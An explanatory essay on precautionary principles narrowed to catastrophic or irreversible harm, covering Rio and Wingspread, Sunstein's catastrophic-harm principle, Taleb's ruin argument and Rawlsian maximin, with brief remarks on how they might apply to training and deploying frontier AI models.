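# Precautionary principles limited to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and what they imply for frontier AI

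## What is a precautionary principle, and why have people tried to narrow it?

A precautionary principle is a rule about when and how to act against a threat that science has not yet established. Its everyday form is "better safe than sorry". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces the idea from German environmental policy of the mid-1970s into European Union law and at least fourteen international documents.

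Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from past cases in which regulators acted too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. For a long time, regulators often treated the lack of proof that it caused lung disease as a reason to do nothing, and by the time there was proof, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Defenders of precaution want a rule that would have required earlier action. They disagree a good deal about what the rule should be, and two short texts from the 1990s illustrate most of the disagreement.

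### Rio and Wingspread

The milder text, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Where such a threat exists, states may not use gaps in the science as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. This does little more than rule out one excuse. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a polluter who takes no precautions still conforms to the principle, provided the polluter never cites scientific uncertainty as the justification. The word "cost-effective" also left room, from the start, for the objection that a measure costs too much.

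Six years later, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", with no requirement that the harm be serious. It calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects, and it has no clause about cost. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public, and calls for decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including "no action".

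The Wingspread statement leaves open how heavy that burden is, though the principle's effect depends heavily on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors a reading in which proponents must show safety up to some threshold rather than with certainty. One sensible argument for putting the burden on proponents is that it gives companies a reason to study their products, which they may prefer not to do if the products count as safe until someone proves otherwise. Other advocates have asked for much more. Sunstein quotes 2002 testimony to the US Senate in which the president of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, wanted a risky activity stopped until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur. Strong precaution is this more demanding version of the Wingspread idea, and it forbids an activity until its proponent shows it is safe.

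### The three parts of every version

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in wording but share a three-part structure, which the philosopher Neil Manson identified in 2002. Turner and Hartzell build on his analysis. The harm condition specifies which kind of damage matters. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage. The recommended precaution can be anything from funding more research to a ban.

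Changing one part while keeping the others gives a different principle. Daniel Steel gives two examples in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), which treats all three parts as adjustable. One rule bans an activity if it might possibly lead to irreversible harm. The other applies if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm, and it calls for a substitute if one is feasible. Both have the same harm condition, but the first would ban many things that the second would leave alone, because a bare possibility is easy to establish.

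People leave the recommended precaution vague more often than any other part of the principle. Turner and Hartzell separate four things that "precautionary measure" can cover: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage if it happens, and preparing to repair it. So someone can agree that a technology calls for precaution without agreeing to abstain from it.

### Four states of knowledge

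The knowledge condition needs more categories than "certain" and "uncertain". *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes four situations, and a game at a fair can illustrate all of them. An urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green. A player draws one, wins $1,000 if it is blue and pays $1,000 if it is green.

- **Risk** is a situation in which the outcomes are known and probabilities can be assigned to them. The player knows that 50 of the balls are green, so the chance of having to pay is 20%.
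- **Knightian uncertainty**, after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which the outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them. The stallholder refuses to disclose the mix. The player still knows that the draw will mean winning or losing $1,000.
- **Bounded uncertainty** is a situation in which a probability is known to lie within a range, but nothing more is known. The stallholder lets slip that between 25 and 50 balls are green. The chance of paying is then somewhere from 10% to 20%, and the player has no ground for favouring any figure in between.
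- **Ignorance** is a situation in which not even the list of possible outcomes is known. The player has no idea what is in the urn or what follows from a draw.

These categories differ by degree. Knowing only that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% is effectively risk, while knowing only that it lies between 1% and 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Usage also varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts partial or imprecise knowledge of probabilities as plain "uncertainty", including the bounded kind.

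The distinctions matter because cost-benefit analysis, the usual method for deciding about dangers, multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. This works under risk, and it leaves room for a fair amount of caution. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is only $19.80, yet most people would take the sure loss, for the same reason that they buy insurance. A regulator could copy that preference without adopting a special principle. The case for a special principle is stronger when no probability can be assigned to the outcomes.

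### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's 2003 article contains the best-known attack on strong precaution. He argues that strong precaution gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

The limit on arsenic in American drinking water was in dispute in 2001, when the government was considering lowering it from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from as few as five a year to more than a hundred, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Strong precaution seems to give an easy answer, which is to lower the limit because nobody has shown that 50 is safe.

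But the tighter limit also had dangers. Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, described places in the West and Midwest where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more. The cost of cleaning the water had forced some water companies there to close, and their customers had dug private wells and were drinking worse water than before. So nobody had shown that a limit of 10 was safe either, once the effects of imposing it are counted. A limit of 30 would be open to both objections. A rule that forbids any step with an unresolved possibility of serious harm therefore forbids 50, 10 and everything between them.

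Sunstein argues that this pattern is general. A precaution can create a substitute risk, as the wells did. It can also prevent a benefit that would have saved lives, as when long testing keeps good drugs off the market along with dangerous ones. Strong precaution looks workable only when people consider one danger and ignore the others.

Defenders have replied that this is a caricature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Randall's argument that the objection relies on two hidden assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. His first point is fair to Rio, which mentions only serious or irreversible damage, but it is weaker for Wingspread, whose harm condition has no lower limit. The objection doesn't seem to need the second assumption, because a rule that forbids every unproven danger forbids both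 options, whatever the relative size of their risks. Relative size matters only once somebody compares the risks. A water regulator could do so by estimating how many people would turn to wells and what they would drink, and might well find that one limit was clearly better. But strong precaution includes no method for weighing one risk against another.

Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the precautionary principle. They say that weak versions, such as Rio's, are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution, and that strong versions are incoherent. The charge of triviality is somewhat overstated. In a 1998 survey that Sunstein cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take economically costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it is really a problem. A weak version rules out that position,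 but it doesn't specify which measures a regulator should take or how much to give up for them.

### What a narrowed principle changes

Narrowing the principle is an attempt to avoid both horns of the dilemma. The most visible change is to the harm condition, which now requires catastrophic or irreversible harm instead of any harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a catastrophic-harm principle and an irreversible-harm principle. Raising the harm threshold is enough to resolve many conflicts. For example, neither five nor a hundred deaths a year would count as a catastrophe on most definitions, so a catastrophic-harm principle would leave the arsenic limit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

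Raising the harm condition is not enough, as Manson showed with a principle that Turner and Hartzell discuss. The principle demands precaution whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, end in catastrophe. It fails in the same way as Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is reason enough to believe in God. God might instead punish people who believe out of that sort of prudence, and the precaution might also end in catastrophe. A principle triggered by bare possibility therefore still leads to paralysis, even if it covers only catastrophic harm.

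So the knowledge condition has to change as well. Narrowed principles usually carry a credibility condition, which requires that a threat be realistic and not merely conceivable. This condition is hard to set because, as Turner and Hartzell warn, a principle that demands too much evidence no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which was the situation it was meant for. When good probabilities are available, cost-benefit analysis can be used instead, and the argument for a special rule is weaker. A narrowed principle is therefore best suited to a threat that is credible but has no assignable probability.

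Even this leaves a gap, because the precaution itself is sometimes a credible source of catastrophe. Steel argues that a fixed threshold of evidence does not cure the incoherence, because the principle recommends both for and against a precaution whenever the precaution's side effects also pass the threshold. The remaining repair is to the third part, where a narrowed principle has to count the precaution's own costs and dangers. Steel's proposal mainly concerns this part.

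| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Recommended precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects not fully established | Unspecified measures; proponent bears the burden of proof |
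| Strong precaution | Any harm to health or the environment | No showing that the activity is safe | Stop the activity until its proponent shows safety |
| Narrowed principles | Catastrophic or irreversible harm | A credible threat with no assignable probability | A measure chosen with its own costs and risks in view |

The last row is a composite. Individual authors fill in the cells differently, and some relax one condition when another is easily met.

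### The activity in question

All of these rules apply to "an activity", but it is not obvious what counts as the activity in artificial intelligence. A frontier training run is a very large computation that produces a model at or near the limit of current AI capability by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In internal use, the developer runs the model for work inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. In a hosted deployment, outsiders get access but the model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can copy and run the model from then on.

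Strong precaution would halt all four until the developer had shown that they were safe. It would also be open to the paralysis objection because, as Sunstein notes, eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety, among other things. A narrowed principle has to be more selective, and its conditions may be met at one stage of a model's life cycle but not at another. Does narrowed precaution apply to the training of frontier models, or only to some of the ways in which developers deploy them?

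## What does the catastrophic-harm principle require?

Whether a narrowed precautionary principle applies to training AI models depends partly on which principle is chosen. Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle has several versions, ranging from the mildest, under which a government should count a small chance of disaster at its full value, to the strongest, under which it should plan for the worst case. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols and a group around the risk writer Nassim Taleb have also proposed principles that cover only catastrophes, and these sometimes conflict with Sunstein's.

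### From one principle to several

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) called his proposal the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. The chapter replaces the general precautionary principle with three narrower ideas: one for catastrophic risks, one for irreversible harms, and a margin of safety for dangers that are worrying but not potentially catastrophic.

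The Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign a probability to it. Sunstein writes that regulators "might well do best" to then follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His example is global warming. He thought the science of the time gave no probabilities for the worst scenarios, and that this was one reason aggressive measures might be justified.

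This version avoids the paralysis of strong precaution because maximin compares the options with each other, so it usually picks one even if all of them could end badly. But it applies to few cases, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis takes over once somebody can put a probability on the catastrophe. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle would cover a company that had no idea how likely its product was to cause a disaster, but not one with a sound estimate that the chance was 1 in 50.

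A year later the principle had a new name and a wider basis. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives it three foundations:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future.
- Risk differs from uncertainty, so regulators need another way to decide when they have no probabilities.

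Only the last of these involves missing probabilities. The other two hold just as well when the probability is known, so the 2006 principle is also relevant to the company with the 1-in-50 estimate. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, from the same year, also argues that a catastrophe can be worse than its death toll suggests, because of its secondary effects. Together these ideas lead to a set of demands, given here roughly in order of strength.

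### Pricing a small chance of disaster

In its mildest form, the principle requires only giving catastrophes their full expected value. Sunstein uses a figure of $6 million per statistical life, close to what American agencies used at the time. The figure reflects how much people ask for to accept small risks. If each of 10,000 people would want about $600 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would want $6 million for one expected death.

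A threat with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 10 million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, or $6 billion at $6 million per life. A government should therefore be willing to pay up to $6 billion to remove the threat, or up to $3 billion to halve its probability.

This is just cost-benefit analysis, so it is fair to ask why it needs its own principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists redundancy among the main objections to precautionary principles, and the objection has some force here. The best defence is that people get this calculation wrong. They tend to round a very small probability down to zero, especially if nothing similar has happened in living memory. The $6 billion would also be hard to defend at the next budget, because in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it would appear to have bought nothing.

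A stronger version adds a premium for secondary effects. If 10 million people died at once, hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail too, and the survivors would suffer in ways they would not if the deaths were spread over decades. A premium of two treats this further damage as equal to the loss of the 10 million lives, so the threat justifies spending up to $12 billion.

The correction for political delay works differently, because it leaves the estimated size of the catastrophe unchanged. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 chance is spread evenly over the next 50 years. A politician who ignores everything after a four-year term will count only 8% of the expected loss, which is 80 lives or $480 million. A $2 billion precaution will then seem too expensive, even though it is well worth buying at the full value of $6 billion. Under the principle, governments should use the full value and be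 suspicious of reasons for waiting. Sunstein objects to delay that only shifts the burden to someone else, but some waiting is sensible, since it can have option value if people will soon know more.

All these versions depend on a probability. If experts could only place the chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the expected loss would be anywhere from 10 lives to 100,000, and the justified spending anywhere from $60 million to $600 billion before any premium. A government couldn't use that calculation to decide whether a $12 billion precaution is worthwhile. The strongest version, attention to the worst case, applies in this situation. Under maximin, the government would buy the precaution unless the precaution's own worst outcome was at least as bad. The price would matter only to the extent that it made that outcome worse. Cost therefore matters much less in the strongest version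 than in the others, which is a good reason to restrict that version to cases where the probabilities are missing.

### Why the premium has a limit

A regulator who accepts that a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths should base the premium on actual damage. A very large premium, or a claim that no amount of spending is too much, needs the same basis. Anyone who proposes a premium of ten for the 10 million deaths is claiming that the secondary effects would be nine times as bad as the deaths, and should be able to describe those effects. Deaths from the collapse of hospitals belong in the premium only if the original estimate of 10 million left them out.

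The money could also prevent deaths from ordinary causes, such as bad roads or dirty air. At $6 million per life, the extra $6 billion that comes with a premium of two could have prevented about 1,000 of them. A premium of 1,000 would justify spending $6 trillion on the threat, enough to prevent a million. If the premium is high enough, the money could prevent more deaths elsewhere than the precaution can be expected to prevent, even with a generous allowance for secondary effects.

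There is also more than one possible catastrophe. A consistent regulator has to apply the same premium to all of them, including any that the precaution might cause. With an infinite premium, a 1-in-10 chance of disaster and a 1-in-a-billion chance would have the same infinite value, so the regulator could not choose between them.

None of this shows that two is the right number, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The reasoning also changes when a catastrophe kills everyone, because no survivors are left to suffer secondary effects. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths needs a different reason, most obviously the loss of future generations.

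### Precautions that are catastrophic themselves

Hartzell-Nichols started as a critic of the precautionary principle. As Lauren Hartzell, she co-wrote the 2004 article with Derek Turner that discussed Manson's objection about catastrophic precautions. Her own principle includes an answer to that objection.

Hartzell-Nichols (2017), in *A Climate of Risk*, defends the Catastrophic Precautionary Principle, which applies only to threats of catastrophe. She thinks people should write separate principles for particular kinds of threat instead of talking about "the" precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her principle has eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know before they act, and what makes a precautionary measure appropriate.

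The catastrophic-harm principle comes with a decision-making framework. Decision-makers use all the available information to assess how likely the harmful outcomes are under different scenarios. They identify every precaution they could take, judge how effective each would be, and name the people or institutions responsible for carrying it out. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies only when probabilities are missing, but this framework lets decision-makers use whatever partial knowledge they have.

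The condition on appropriate measures is easiest to see in solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might prevent a climate catastrophe, but it might also cause one, for example if the spraying stopped suddenly and temperatures shot up. Hartzell-Nichols (2012), in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management*, argues that no form of it that threatens catastrophe can be an appropriate precaution against climate change. She allows research only if it aims to find out whether some form would neither create a new threat of catastrophe nor worsen an existing one.

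This condition directly answers Manson. The principle cannot recommend a measure that itself threatens catastrophe, because such a measure doesn't qualify as a precaution. The same condition would count against the argument that careful developers should build very powerful AI before careless ones do. If the careful developer's model also threatened catastrophe, building it would not be an appropriate precaution, even if there were other reasons to build it.

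However, the condition causes trouble when no safe option is left. Suppose continued warming had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and solar radiation management would reduce the total chance to 5%, including its own risks. The comparison clearly favours using it, but the principle rules it out as a precaution. Hartzell-Nichols could reply that cutting emissions is usually possible as well, and that a measure can be the lesser evil without being an appropriate precaution. This is reasonable as long as emissions cuts are still available and would work in time. If they aren't or wouldn't, people need some other rule to choose between two catastrophic risks.

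Precaution in her sense also includes preparing for harm that is already on its way. Shockley and Light (2014) report in *Adapting to a Perilous Planet* that she argues for a strong precautionary principle in climate adaptation and wants the United Nations climate negotiations to build it into their adaptation policies.

Her treatment of cost is less definite than Sunstein's. The encyclopedia's summary of her framework mentions effectiveness and responsibility but no ceiling on spending. The side effect that clearly disqualifies a measure is another threat of catastrophe. She is also wary of economic estimates. In his endorsement of her 2017 book, the philosopher Henry Shue says it shows that leading economic analyses underestimate the social cost of carbon because their basic assumptions hide uncertain dangers of catastrophe. If that is right, a regulator who only compared a precaution's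 price with one of those estimates would spend too little.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a principle that covers fewer threats than Sunstein's but is far stricter about them. It applies to harm that is systemic, meaning that it spreads through a connected system instead of staying where it began, and that could end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler has no money left to bet. For society as a whole, their examples of ruin are human extinction and the end of all life on the planet.

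If an action is suspected of carrying such a risk, its proponents must show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe before anyone takes it. This is close to strong precaution, but it applies only to a small class of threats. Proponents can also satisfy the principle by changing the action so that it can no longer lead to ruin.

Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear power. A nuclear accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the danger at length, and at a small scale it stays local. Taleb and colleagues would therefore use cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power unless it grew so large that the threat stopped being local. Modified crops can spread and cross-breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate them again. These crops were also already widespread in the United States, where they made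 up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in 2014. Taleb and colleagues conclude that the principle should severely limit them.

The other half of the test is whether the harm has "fat tails", meaning that a single extreme event can outweigh all the rest. Body weight has thin tails, since no adult weighs as much as ten average ones. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. When harm has fat tails, a record without disasters is a poor guide to the future. Their example is the financial system, whose calm decades before 2008 misled people who relied on the data. They also argue that doubts about a scientific model justify more caution. Someone who distrusts climate models should expect a wider range of outcomes, including worse ones.

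It is much easier to show that something spreads than to show that it could cause ruin. Invasive species spread and cannot be recalled, but they have not come close to ending human life. Taleb and colleagues say the essential question is whether global harm is possible, and for modified crops they refer to effects with "unknown downsides". That is close to the bare possibility that Manson warned about. Taleb and colleagues do exclude some risks as having practically no chance of happening, arguing that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, but few new technologies could ever have a record like that.

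### Repeating a small risk

Their argument for such a strict rule starts from repetition. Say that each trial of an activity has the same probability p of ruin, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The probability of ruin at some point in those n trials is therefore:

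1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 0.1% chance of ruin each time, the total grows as follows.

| Number of trials | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The total probability of ruin approaches 100% as the trials continue, however small the probability p of ruin in each one. Taleb and colleagues point out that each exposure looks reasonable on its own, and that the next will look reasonable for the same reason. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

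The mathematics is correct, but it depends on both assumptions. The first is that p is constant. If people learn from each trial and halve the danger every time, starting from 0.1%, the total chance of ruin never rises above 0.2%, even after infinitely many trials. If the danger doubles each time instead, the total reaches about 72% after ten trials. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether an activity is becoming safer or more dangerous, and a series of AI models, each more capable than the last, could go either way.

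The trials may not be independent either. Suppose scientists are 90% sure a technology is harmless, but if they are wrong, each use has a 1% chance of causing ruin. The chance of ruin from the first use is again 0.1%. But after 1,000 uses, the chance of ruin is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the technology is harmless. Similarly, a thousand conversations with one AI model are not independent tests of whether AI is dangerous, because they all involve the same model with the same flaws.

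A clean record is therefore some evidence of safety, though often less than people assume. In this example, 100 uses without disaster would lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. Taleb and colleagues are right that survival so far does not prove there is no risk.

Even with both assumptions, the formula shows only that nobody can repeat the exposure forever, not that a single exposure is unacceptable. A society could accept a total chance of ruin of 1%, allow ten trials at 0.1% each, and then stop. It might well fail to stop, because the eleventh trial would look as harmless as the first. That serious worry about how people behave supports setting a limit in advance, but not treating a single 0.1% risk as a certainty.

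### Infinite costs

Taleb and colleagues have another argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for ruin even when the probability is known. Sunstein agrees that unknown probabilities call for care, but he would return to cost-benefit analysis once the probability was known.

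They also say that potential gains are always finite, which is inconsistent with how they measure harm. If duration makes a harm infinite, it should do the same for a benefit, such as the eradication of smallpox, which could help every later generation. If humanity will not last forever in any case, such benefits are finite, but so is the harm of extinction, although it is enormous.

Refusing to act can also increase the chance of ruin. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% chance of extinction every year, and a new technology would cut this to 0.1% but has a one-off 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Over a century, the total chance of extinction is about 18% without the technology and just under 10% with it. A rule that requires near-certainty of safety would forbid the technology, even though anyone whose only aim was to avoid ruin would take the risk.

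The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a similar rule in 2003, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It rules out any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. In the example, it would rule out both the technology and the decision to do without it, leaving no options. Assigning ruin an infinite cost leads to the same difficulty, since both options then have an infinite expected cost. Choosing between them requires comparing their probabilities of ruin, which is the kind of weighing the ruin argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

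### The same odds, different verdicts

The principles also differ on how bad an outcome must be before they apply. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, which was a catastrophe by any ordinary standard but not ruin in the sense of human extinction. If the earlier threat could kill 10 million people and certainly no more, Taleb and colleagues would presumably leave it to ordinary risk management, while Sunstein's premium would justify spending up to $12 billion on it. Taleb and colleagues would want to know whether 10 million really was the limit, because they count pandemics among fat-tailed harms.

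If the 1-in-10,000 chance were of human extinction, the basic expected-value test and the ruin argument would switch positions. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, or $4.8 trillion at $6 million each, not counting future generations. An activity with benefits of $10 trillion would pass the expected-value test. Under the ruin argument, its developers could not proceed until they were nearly certain it was safe. The two rules would therefore give opposite answers on frontier AI if it offers benefits on that scale with a risk of that kind.

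## When does it make sense to choose by the worst case?

An expected-value test needs a probability, such as the 1 in 10,000 used above. When nobody can supply one, the strongest version of the catastrophic-harm principle uses maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions, and even John Rawls, the political philosopher who made it famous, defended it only for a special kind of situation.

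### How maximin works

Rawls (1999) explains the rule in *A Theory of Justice* with an example in which a person chooses among three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances holds. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
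| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin favours C, whose worst outcome is a gain of $500, while A could lose $700 and B could lose $800. This looks sensible as long as the chooser knows nothing about the circumstances. But if circumstance 3 had a 90% chance and circumstance 1 a 10% chance, B would bring in $1,180 on average and C only $770. Maximin would still favour C, because it doesn't take likelihoods into account.

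Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, however good the others are. Rawls describes a choice between an option that pays either nothing or n, and one that pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000 and the payments are in dollars, the first option could pay $1,000 and the second at most $1. Maximin requires the second, because its worst outcome, a tenth of a cent, is better than nothing. Rawls accepts that choosing the second becomes irrational once n is large enough, and writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty".

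Maximin is attractive because it requires so little information. A person has to rank the outcomes but doesn't have to say how much better or worse they are. In 1993 the economist David Kelsey used this to defend such rules against the complaint that they sacrifice a lot for a little. He argued that "a lot" and "a little" have no meaning if people can only rank the outcomes. That is fair, but Sunstein points out that people often can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. This is easy when the outcomes are measured in dollars.

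### Crossing the street

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

One reply is that staying put has worst cases too. A person who never crosses a street may die in a house fire, or of an illness that a doctor on the other side could have treated. Maximin requires comparing the worst outcomes of all the options, including doing nothing.

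If the worst outcome is death whether or not someone crosses the street, the two options tie under maximin. The rule then permits crossing but doesn't help people decide whether to cross. People cross because the danger is tiny and they want something on the other side, and maximin takes neither fact into account. I would not be surprised if most real choices involving a remote chance of death were ties of this kind.

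A better reply to Harsanyi is that crossing a street is a case of risk, because accident statistics give a usable probability of an accident. His example is therefore a poor test of a rule meant for situations where no such probability is available.

### The conditions for using it

Rawls needed maximin for one decision in particular. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing what place in it they will have. He lists three features, borrowed from the economist William Fellner, that make maximin plausible there. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on them, which he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. With the credibility condition that Gardiner added, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

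- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The possible outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In Gardiner's example, a person must choose between two offers. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second, and almost everyone would choose it. Its worst outcome is a slap on the wrist, and few people would risk being shot for the chance of doing $100 better than that.

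Knowing the probabilities could reverse this choice. Sunstein imagines that the first offer has a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100, and that the second has the same chance of ending in the slap. The chance of being shot is then 1 in 10 million. Even if the shot were fatal, that risk would be valued at only about 60 cents, at $6 million per statistical life, so the first offer would be better.

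Rawls says the conditions work best together, as the example shows. If the reward in the first offer were a cure for a fatal illness instead of $100, someone with that illness might reasonably take it. If the bad outcome were only a bruise, there would be nothing unacceptable to avoid.

Gardiner thinks his principle fits ordinary precautions such as buying insurance. Insurance is an imperfect example, because insurers know quite well how often houses burn down. It shows that people will pay to avoid a terrible loss, but not that they do so because the probabilities are unknown. His main policy example, climate change, fits better. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and he argues that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He sees the dispute over climate policy as being about whether these conditions hold,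 not about the principle.

He also thought genetically modified crops met the conditions. Sunstein says this example now looks badly out of date, and he treats it as a warning about applying such arguments to specific problems. The conditions depend on what people know at the time, so a technology can meet them when it is new and stop meeting them later.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the core cases. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. This may well be right about precaution in general, but Gardiner's principle could still be sound advice wherever its four conditions hold, even if people take many sensible precautions for other reasons.

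The condition about caring little for gains is the hardest to meet. *The Argument for Rawls's Principles* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, questions whether it holds even in Rawls's own case. The gains there include income and opportunity, which Rawls defines as goods that everyone wants, and some people may want much more of them. According to the encyclopedia, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The condition could then hold for a technology with enormous benefits, possibly including AI, but it would rest on a much bigger moral claim. The example of preferring a slap to a bullet when only $100 is at stake doesn't support that claim.

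### What makes a threat credible?

Most philosophers who defend precaution require that a possible disaster be at least minimally plausible. Otherwise, anyone could change what maximin recommends by imagining a worse disaster. Jeroen Hopster (2021) collects several names for this requirement. Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner speaks of realistic outcomes, and Carter and Peterson borrow the term *de minimis* from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

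Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must think it very improbable, and so knows something about its probability. He asks how the same person can also say that no probabilities are available.

Bounded uncertainty can let an agency exclude far-fetched threats before applying maximin. A health agency might be confident that the chance of an alien invasion next year is below 1 in a billion, and that the chance of a dangerous virus escaping from a certain laboratory is well above that, without knowing whether the chance of escape is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. It could ignore the invasion and still have no usable probability for the escape. But it would have to choose a cut-off, and under maximin a threat just above the cut-off can determine the whole policy while one just below it is ignored.

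David Resnik, another philosopher, prefers to judge credibility by scientific argument. According to the encyclopedia, he would ask questions such as whether the threat is coherent, whether it has precedents or close analogies, and how well it explains the evidence. These questions don't require probabilities. But Resnik accepts that a threat can be plausible in this sense and still be almost impossible. Under maximin, such a threat would count as much as a likely one. Resnik avoids this problem by rejecting maximin and calling for "reasonable measures" that are proportional to the threat and cost-effective.

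### Is the rule trivial, or far too cautious?

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing. The first, which he finds the weakest, is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a philosophical argument to see that. Gardiner's conditions seem to confine maximin to such cases.

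Sunstein replies that real disputes are rarely so easy. A country that applied maximin to climate change would spend a great deal immediately. Energy prices would rise, probably increasing unemployment and poverty, and people would care very much about that. So he thinks the serious question is whether regulators should follow maximin when it is expensive. Doing so would require dropping the condition about caring little for gains, and he says it is far from obvious that they should.

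I also think institutions do the obvious thing less reliably than the objection implies. Farber (2012) reports in *Uncertainty* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. An agency that leaves a threat out of its analysis may miss even cheap precautions against it.

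Many economists objected to Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose this way, since anyone else would accept a slightly lower minimum for a large enough gain. Sunstein illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first offers great wealth and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Hardly anyone would want the second option, but maximin favours it because its worst outcome is less bad.

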